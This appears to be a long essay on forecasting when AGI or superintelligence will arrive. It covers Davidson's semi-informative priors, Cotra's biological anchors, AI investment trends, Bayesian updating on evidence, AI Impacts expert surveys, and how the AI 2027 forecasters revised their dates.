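Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of AGI by a particular year using almost no information about how AI works. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that is usually taken as the start of AI research. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI, measured in researchers and computing power, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems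 can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give. His definition of AGI also required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

He started with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. For AI, each year is a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

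The rule gives absurd results early on. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) calculates that people at the Dartmouth conference should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. In 2020, after decades of failure, the rule still gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson kept the idea of yearly trials but replaced the 50 percent with a lower starting chance. He chose it by looking at how long other ambitious goals had taken, including technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and used 1 in 300 as his central figure.

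Each failure then lowers the chance slightly. On his preferred settings, a chance of 1/300 in the first year becomes 1/301 after one failure and 1/302 after two. Counting 1956 itself, there had been 65 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/365. To get the chance for the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them:

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380 = 364/380

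Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of failing every year is 364/380. The chance of success is therefore 16/380, or about 4 percent.

The long record of failure lowers Davidson's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/365. Some people think human-level machines probably won't arrive soon because AI researchers have promised them since the 1950s. On Davidson's method, most of that pessimism has to come from a belief about how hard the problem was to begin with. He found that a probability much below 5 percent by 2036 would require someone to have expected, before the research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

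The same calculation also shows that "eventually" could mean centuries. The chance of AGI within *m* years after 2020 is *m*/(364 + *m*), which approaches certainty as *m* grows, as Harris's argument suggests, but doesn't reach one-half until 2384. With Laplace's much higher starting chance, it would reach one-half in the 2080s. The rule would then be close to Lindy's law, which says that whatever has lasted a given time can be expected to last about as long again.

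AI projects use far more researchers and computing power now than in 1956, so calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, or as a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would fit many more trials into the years before 2036.

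| Chance of AGI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, counting calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| By 2036, counting researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| By 2036, counting computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| By 2036, overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2100, overall | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The overall central estimate starts with equal weight on the three ways of counting and a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. Davidson chose these weights by intuition and says others using his method would get different results. The first-year chance matters most, and it comes from a loose comparison with other technologies. I would not read much into the difference between 8 percent and 12 percent. But the numbers show that someone who knows nothing about AI systems has no good reason to put the chance of AGI by 2036 near zero or near one-half.

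The estimate is only a prior, and Epoch AI lists the missing evidence about AI systems among the method's weaknesses. In 2022 this omission seemed to make the near-term probabilities too high, because the AI systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. By 2026 it may well make them too low, because the person in isolation still doesn't know that machines can write software and prove theorems, and the extra years without AGI have made them slightly more pessimistic.

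### Dating AI by the size of the brain

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already tried a method that used more information. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) forecast when we would have "transformative AI", meaning AI that could make the world economy grow roughly ten times as fast as it does now. *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarizes her question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

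Her method is known as "biological anchors" because she used biology to guess how much computation the training would take. Several of her guesses started from the computing power of the human brain. A larger one added up the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She combined the guesses in a weighted average, and Epoch AI notes that she reserved 10 percent of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

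To turn this into a date, she needed to know how fast AI developers were closing the gap. That depends on the growth in their spending, in the computation a dollar buys, and in the efficiency of their algorithms. Multiplying these three growth factors gives the growth in "effective compute". If algorithms become twice as efficient, for example, a developer can get the same result with half the computation, so effective compute doubles even with the same chips.

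In 2020 the most advanced language model, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives Cotra's median estimate for human-level AI as 10^35, a trillion times more. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, covering that distance takes about 22 years. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it takes less than 12. This calculation leaves out the spread of her estimates and any change in the growth rate, so it doesn't reproduce her published dates. Using the wrong growth rate can change the result by a decade, while setting the target ten times too low changes it by only a year or two.

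According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary, Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by about 2050. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that it had badly underestimated the growth of effective compute. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7.

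She forecast spending and the price of computation well, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which Epoch AI estimates they have done by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when they became about 200 percent more efficient.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that a program from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. She assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't work directly on a system that nobody has built yet, as they can on a narrow test. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest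 improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Alexander reports that with corrected numbers, a later model built on Cotra's gives a date of about 2030. John Crox recalculated that model, which Davidson published in 2023, in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). The original model predicted that AI would be able to do all economically valuable work by about 2040, but when Crox put in the faster growth of computing power and algorithms, the date moved only to late 2034.

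The rest of the shift came from what AI systems could already do. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. This meant full automation was probably closer than the comparison with brains had suggested, so he cut his estimate of the effective compute it required from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Together the two changes gave a date of late 2028. His figure of about 2030 is an average across three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035.

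So correcting the inputs does not by itself move the date from the 2050s to 2030. Part of the change depends on a judgement about existing AI systems, and Crox admits that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with data. His earliest scenario had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

Cotra's critics had made many of these points in advance. One, who writes as Nostalgebraist, mainly objected that her complicated model rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added, almost as an aside, that her estimate of algorithmic progress had little evidence behind it, and this second objection turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as fixed. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He expected either that deep learning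 would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or that somebody would invent a better method before the 2050s. Alexander thinks that deep learning did succeed sooner, and that no such new method has appeared.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms of it. He thought it was never a good way to find a particular year but was better for finding rough limits. Nearly every version of the calculation implied that transformative AI was likely this century. The mistake about algorithms barely weakens that conclusion, because correcting it only brings the date forward.

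### How the dates have held up

Forecasters had been giving dates for decades before Cotra. Chalmers collected several of these forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a newer forecasting model, adds those of Moravec, who, like Cotra, compared computers with brains.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 |
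| Moravec | 1988 | AGI in 2010, revised in 1999 to 2040 |
| Vernor Vinge, science fiction writer | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI probably before 2100, but surprising before 2040 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI by about 2050, with even odds |
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI by 2036 with 8 percent probability, by 2100 with 20 percent |

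Good's date and Moravec's first date have passed, and both were too early. Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates are still four years away. Nobody can yet say that Cotra's date was too late, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. When people call her date wrong, they mean that newer forecasts are much earlier, but those could be wrong too. The growth rate she used can be checked, because people have measured it since. She gave a 10 percent chance to 2031 or earlier, so AI that transformed the economy by then would be surprising under her forecast but would not refute it.

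The early arguments look better on the direction of progress. Harris had no LLMs to point to in 2016, and machines have since kept improving, at a much wider range of tasks than before. This counts against anyone who expected AI to stall at its 2016 level, but less against someone who expected steady improvement to stop below human level, since that person would also have predicted most of what has happened.

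Cotra made a more specific bet, that more effective compute would keep producing more capable AI. Many people doubted this at the time, but so far she has been right. Chalmers had thought that hardware trends were a poor guide because the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. Cotra forecast spending and chips fairly well but did not foresee how fast algorithms would improve, which suggests he had a point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

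*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the track record of forecasts based on the brain as surprisingly good, citing Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who around 2000 also expected AGI in the late 2020s. That seems a little generous, because Moravec's first date was off by at least 16 years, and people tend to remember the forecasters whose dates now look reasonable and forget the others. Still, when AI could do very little, Kurzweil and Legg chose dates that many people now find plausible.

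Having capable systems to study has not made the dates stable. The forecasters behind that model follow the evidence closely, but their dates have moved by several years within about a year. Their earlier model, from April 2025, gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for AI that could do all of a company's coding. The new model, in December 2025, gave 2032, mostly because they had changed how they modelled the automation of research. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again.

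### How today's systems pay for the next ones

Harris expected people to keep improving their machines because intelligence is valuable. That was a good reason before LLMs existed, and it would still be a reason if LLMs had failed. But how much people invest depends on whether they expect to get their money back, and AI systems that already work have done more than anything else to persuade them that they will.

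In Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, spending accelerates as AGI comes closer, and the extra money speeds up progress in both hardware and algorithms. *Takeoff speeds update* describes a "wake-up", when important investors and governments realise that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year, and so start spending as fast as they can. AI systems can also speed up progress more directly, by doing some of the research.

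The persistence argument and the argument from current systems are therefore not fully independent. Suppose someone gives two reasons to expect superintelligence soon: progress is fast, and today's models are impressive. Part of the reason progress is fast is that impressive models attracted the money for bigger ones, so they are partly counting the same evidence twice. The problem affects even Davidson's isolated person. If they learned from their yearly update that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing severalfold each year, they could guess, without hearing anything else about the systems, that they were doing something useful.

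The overlap hardly matters to the claim that someone will build superintelligence eventually, because people worked on AI for decades with little money and would probably have continued. It matters a great deal to the claim that superintelligence is coming soon, because forecasts of an early arrival assume that computing power will keep growing at a rate that only enormous investment can support.

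So far the investment has grown. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, some of it in leases of up to 30 years.

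Investors then became less sure. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, The Next Web, November 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). These worries include both of Chalmers's kinds of defeater.

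A fall in share prices shows that investors expect lower profits or see more risk, not that AI has stopped improving or that companies have stopped building. Companies also can't easily get out of long leases. But the build-out depends increasingly on borrowed money. The Next Web reports that the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in. If lenders also became nervous, spending could slow within a year or two, regardless of what the models could do by then.

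Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long in any case. Another four years of 80 percent growth would take the four companies to nearly $8 trillion a year. *Takeoff speeds update* predicts that limits will start to slow this growth around 2030, when the data centres for a single new generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Forecasts of AGI by about 2030 therefore rely on unusually fast growth that is likely to end at about the same time. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, developers will have to rely more on better algorithms, and AGI could be delayed by much more than a few years.

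## How much a capable model should change a belief

Davidson's isolated person never hears what AI systems can do. Suppose they come out of isolation in 2026 and learn that machines write software and prove famous theorems. They should become more confident that superintelligence is coming. How much more confident depends on the exact claim and how sure of it they already were.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is true in one case for every four in which it is false. The rule is then:

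odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist if superintelligence is possible as if it is impossible. Someone who was 20 percent sure that it is possible starts with odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 4, so they should go from doubting it to being 71 percent sure. Someone who was already 95 percent sure starts with odds of 19 to 1 and ends with 190 to 1, or 99.5 percent, a rise of less than five percentage points.

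Suppose the woman had given superintelligence only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2040. If the likelihood ratio for that claim is also ten, her odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53 percent. The same AI systems that barely changed her belief about whether superintelligence is possible would greatly change her belief about when it might arrive.

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

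| Probability before | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 25% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 91% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The likelihood ratio can also differ between claims. If someone's main doubt is that intelligence may have a ceiling slightly above the best humans, the ratio for the claim that superintelligence is possible is close to one, because the systems of 2026 might look the same with or without that ceiling.

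### Evidence has to be able to cut both ways

If seeing something would make a person more confident, then looking for it and not finding it has to make them less confident. Imagine a man in 2020 who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at 50 percent. He thinks the chance that some AI system will be able to do a day of skilled programming by 2026 is 60 percent if superintelligence is coming by 2040, and 20 percent if it isn't.

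If such a system appears, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 20, or three, and he moves to 75 percent. If none appears, he compares the chances of not seeing one, 40 percent and 80 percent. That ratio is one-half, so he drops to 33 percent.

In 2020 he thinks he has a 40 percent chance of ending up at 75 percent and a 60 percent chance of ending up at 33 percent. The average, weighted by those chances, is 50 percent, where he started. The same is true of any evidence. Anyone who expects next year's news to make them more confident, on average, should become more confident now.

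Many people count the broken promises of AI research as evidence against superintelligence. That is reasonable, although Davidson's method gives past failures less weight than one might expect. But people who do this also have to count the promises that researchers kept. If a critic became less confident in superintelligence when programs couldn't hold a conversation, but didn't become more confident when they could, his confidence can only fall.

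Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they excuse every failed method as an early attempt and treat ChatGPT as proof. Their position is partly defensible, because a success can change a belief more than a failure does. Suppose that in 2025 a woman thought there was a 10 percent chance of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if superintelligence was coming by 2040, and a 1 percent chance if it wasn't. Alpöge and Claude's proof in November 2026 should multiply her odds of superintelligence by 2040 by ten. If there had been no proof, those odds should have fallen by only about a tenth, since she didn't expect one either way, but she couldn't have treated its absence as no evidence at all.

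AI Futures Project applied this test to the claims of AI company employees, some of whom expect to automate all of their coding before 2029. Outsiders often ignore such claims because the companies profit from them. AI Futures Project reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected this automation, people would take that as a good reason to think it wasn't going to happen. So the fact that some employees do expect it must be evidence in favour, though far from conclusive.

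### Views that predict nothing along the way

Some views about superintelligence are hard to test in this way because they don't include predictions about what AI should look like beforehand. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, raised this problem in an online exchange with Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come quickly from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. The AI industry was earning about a billion dollars a year at the time, and Christiano asked how much economic impact other AI systems should have before superintelligence arrives.

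Byrnes answered that his view doesn't predict the impact of LLMs. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody faults for not predicting the half-life of tritium. He would instead estimate the impact of LLMs by looking at what they do and how large the markets are.

Christiano complained that if a view makes no prediction about intermediate systems, other people can't tell how those systems should change their opinion of it. He also thought Byrnes was making a prediction without admitting it. If ordinary AI transformed the world first, the sudden arrival of the other kind would matter much less, so Byrnes must expect the usefulness of ordinary AI to level off somewhere. Christiano asked where, and why it could reach a trillion dollars a year but not ten trillion.

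Byrnes is right that a theory doesn't have to predict everything. But a person who believes the theory has other beliefs too, and can use them to make a forecast that might turn out wrong. Byrnes went on to make one, saying he mostly expected LLMs to level off at helping intelligent people rather than replacing them. If LLMs replace such people on a large scale, that will count against him.

Christiano said his confidence that scaled-up deep learning would transform the world had risen from 25 percent to about 50 percent. He thought that what people had seen of AI's abilities and revenue was almost certain to happen if this belief was true, and had perhaps a 25 percent chance of happening if it was false. Evidence about four times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false would raise confidence from 25 percent to 57 percent. The change he reported implies evidence only three times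 as likely.

A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated a related update, on whether superintelligence will emerge abruptly from a small project or more gradually, with large economic effects along the way. The gradual view predicted enormous investment in AI and the abrupt view made no prediction about it, so after the investment happened, the commenter moved towards the gradual view by about 2 to 1. An update of that size would reduce someone's confidence in the abrupt view from 90 percent to 82 percent, and the commenter acknowledged that it makes little difference to people who are very confident.

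These ratios are much smaller than ten. With a ratio of three, the woman who gave superintelligence by 2040 a 10 percent chance would move to 25 percent. That is a large change, but she would still think it probably won't happen.

### How people overstate or understate the evidence

Bayes' rule is easy to apply once someone has a likelihood ratio. Most mistakes come from choosing the ratio badly.

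One mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose the woman at 10 percent sees an AI system improve on ten benchmarks, and judges that each improvement is twice as probable if superintelligence is coming by 2040. If the ten results were independent, she could multiply the ten twos together to get a ratio of 1,024, which would raise her probability to over 99 percent. But a system that gets better at following a long argument will improve at law exams, medical exams and physics problems. If all ten scores rose for one reason, the combined ratio is still about two, and she should move to 18 percent.

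Agreement among AI models can mislead people in the same way. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 LLMs how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. When AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their answers are therefore probably not 241 independent estimates, and asking another hundred models would add very little evidence.

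A different mistake is to decide in hindsight that a machine's achievement was inevitable and is therefore no evidence of anything. Byrnes argued that a billion dollars a year in revenue should not have surprised anyone, because the translation industry is worth about $60 billion a year and computers could already translate badly in the 1990s. He admitted that he was guessing what people had found obvious without checking what they had said. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious to him that a system trained to imitate human text could write useful code or handle customer support.

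Forecasts written down beforehand are the best protection against hindsight. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares such forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own forecast from March 2025, which readers had accused of repeating company hype, also underestimated progress. So most people who now find this progress unsurprising would have predicted less of it in advance.

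People also overstate the evidence when they forget other ways it could have come about. Suppose a model gets a very high score on a difficult exam. A woman thinks the score has an 80 percent chance if the model has broad reasoning ability and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 16. Then she remembers that the questions and answers may have leaked into its training data. She puts the chance of a leak at 30 percent, and thinks a leak would give even a model without broad ability a 90 percent chance of such a score. The chance of the score without broad ability is now 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 90, or about 30 percent, so the ratio drops to less than three.

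Other explanations are that LLMs repeat patterns from human text and that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. Naam argues for the second in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, saying that test designers choose tasks a computer can mark. Even if only partly true, each of these explanations makes high scores more likely in a world where superintelligence is far away, and so lowers the ratio.

This is also why people can agree about every test result and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected it before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. But someone who expects rapid progress on benchmarks can still expect human-level AI to take much longer if they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly.

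METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, recently spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR considered the possible causes one at a time and, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, ruled out extra computing power. It thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted so long. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from Anthropic using its own AI to do research.

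The cause matters for forecasting because a breakthrough speeds up progress only for a while, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep speeding it up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. That makes the figure weaker evidence than it would be if they could check it.

### What AI researchers said before and after ChatGPT

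AI Impacts has run nearly the same survey of AI researchers four times, so its surveys are the best record of how experts responded to the new systems. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a separate question, it asks when every occupation could be fully automated.

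*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, describes how the forecasts are made. Half of the respondents are given years and estimate the probability that machines will reach a milestone by each one, while the other half are given probabilities and estimate the years. Each person's answers form three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fit a curve to them. They then combine everyone's curves into a single forecast, and the dates below are the years in which it reaches 50 percent.

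| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first two of these surveys. The change looks even larger next to the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave 2061 as the date for every task, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). That date moved by two years over the next six years, then by twelve years in about fourteen months.

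The change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. GPT-4, a much more capable model, came out in March 2023. AI Impacts notes that the sample also changed, from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023, so the average could have moved without anyone changing their mind. A 2019 survey avoided this problem by going back to 49 people who had answered in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their forecasts had not changed significantly. But 49 people are too few to detect a modest change, and they answered before GPT-3 existed.

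The wording of the question had a much larger effect than ChatGPT did. In 2023 the forecast date for machines taking over every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That makes little sense, because it is hard to think of an occupation that machines couldn't take over if they could do every task. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, says the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large.

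So the dates themselves are not very reliable, but the changes between surveys are more so, because the surveys asked the same question and both dates moved earlier both times.

Comparing dates across different surveys is even riskier, because their definitions can differ. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, which is almost the same as the 2042 of the latest AI Impacts survey. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, points out that Müller and Bostrom's definition was much less demanding. It required a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts requires machines to beat people at every task. The similar dates therefore don't show that a decade of progress left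 expectations unchanged.

These medians aren't enough to calculate the likelihood ratio the experts gave to the evidence of 2022 and 2023. Bayes' rule requires probabilities for the same year from both surveys. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 2022 forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2059, so its probability for 2047 must have been lower, but it could have been 49 percent or 30 percent.

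AI Impacts published the 2024 survey, the newest in the series, in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old. About 10 percent of the 19,874 addresses it wrote to led to a response. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took the names.

Two polls from 2026 are more recent but don't repeat the AI Impacts questions. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median answer was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. This is eight years later than the date in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, even though the milestone seems easier. The difference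 most likely arose because the panel contains different kinds of expert, rather than because experts became more sceptical.

In October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI research papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and another 19 percent within five. These dates are all much earlier than the panel's date of 2050. But the poll is small, and it defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard to satisfy than the panel's.

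The poll also shows that people can expect AGI soon without expecting today's methods to produce it. Just over half of the respondents said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and about two-thirds said it existed or would come within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. Some may have answered carelessly, but others presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

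Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have kept an unusually detailed record of how their AI forecasts changed. In April 2025 they and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each of them thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates below are their previous estimates minus the year and a half by which they said those estimates had moved.

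| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The two forecasters' dates were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Shared evidence should bring people with different priors closer together, but Lifland thinks he moved to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Agreement between two forecasters is weaker evidence if they influenced each other.

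Lifland also gave probabilities for the same year before and after seeing new evidence, which the surveys lack. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little more than a 10 percent chance by 2036. In July 2022, after badly underestimating how fast models would improve on two tests, one of them in mathematics, he gave it about 20 percent. His odds rose from about 1:9 to 1:4, so he treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of slightly more than two. This is close to Christiano's three and the commenter's two.

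Both men moved their dates later during 2025, but several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing two different statistics. The year 2027 had been the forecasters' mode, the year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. The later dates in the articles were medians. When a forecast includes a small chance of very long delays, its median is later than its mode, so the comparison suggests a change even where there was none. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

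Some of the real change in the AI Futures Project's forecast came from slower progress than the group had expected, but much of it came from rebuilding its model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding. This change in how the group reasoned from the evidence would have moved its forecast dates even without new developments in AI.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates by about a year and a half. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kokotajlo had thought it was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's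 Claude Opus 4.6. That model's results were also among the data behind the faster trend, so he may have counted it twice, although the two estimates concern different things.

*AI 2027 Update* describes a similar change of mind. It was published by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the dates for *AI 2027* and had been the most cautious contributor. In April 2026 its author moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031. He was struck by how many events resembled the scenario, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and a new model that was unexpectedly good at hacking. He admitted that he couldn't measure how many of the details had come true. People easily notice the parts of a long story that fit, and a dispute over military contracts is weak evidence of how soon machines will outperform programmers.

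The AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates again in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

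Kokotajlo and his colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

Lifland and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update the model, although the update doesn't look like the calculations above. The model produces many possible histories. They discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate and checked when the rest reached a superhuman AI researcher. Half did so by February 2027. When they also required the histories to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the date by which half had done so became later. Simpler methods, which extended recent trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

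A result this unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. If another reasonable model had given it a 20 percent chance, the result should multiply the odds in favour of that model by at least five. The histories that survived the filter come from the extremes of the old model's range, where its assumptions are least reliable. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. One obvious candidate is their assumption that AI would do little to speed up research before it could automate coding, which in December 2025 had led them to forecast later dates.

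Others were surprised too. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

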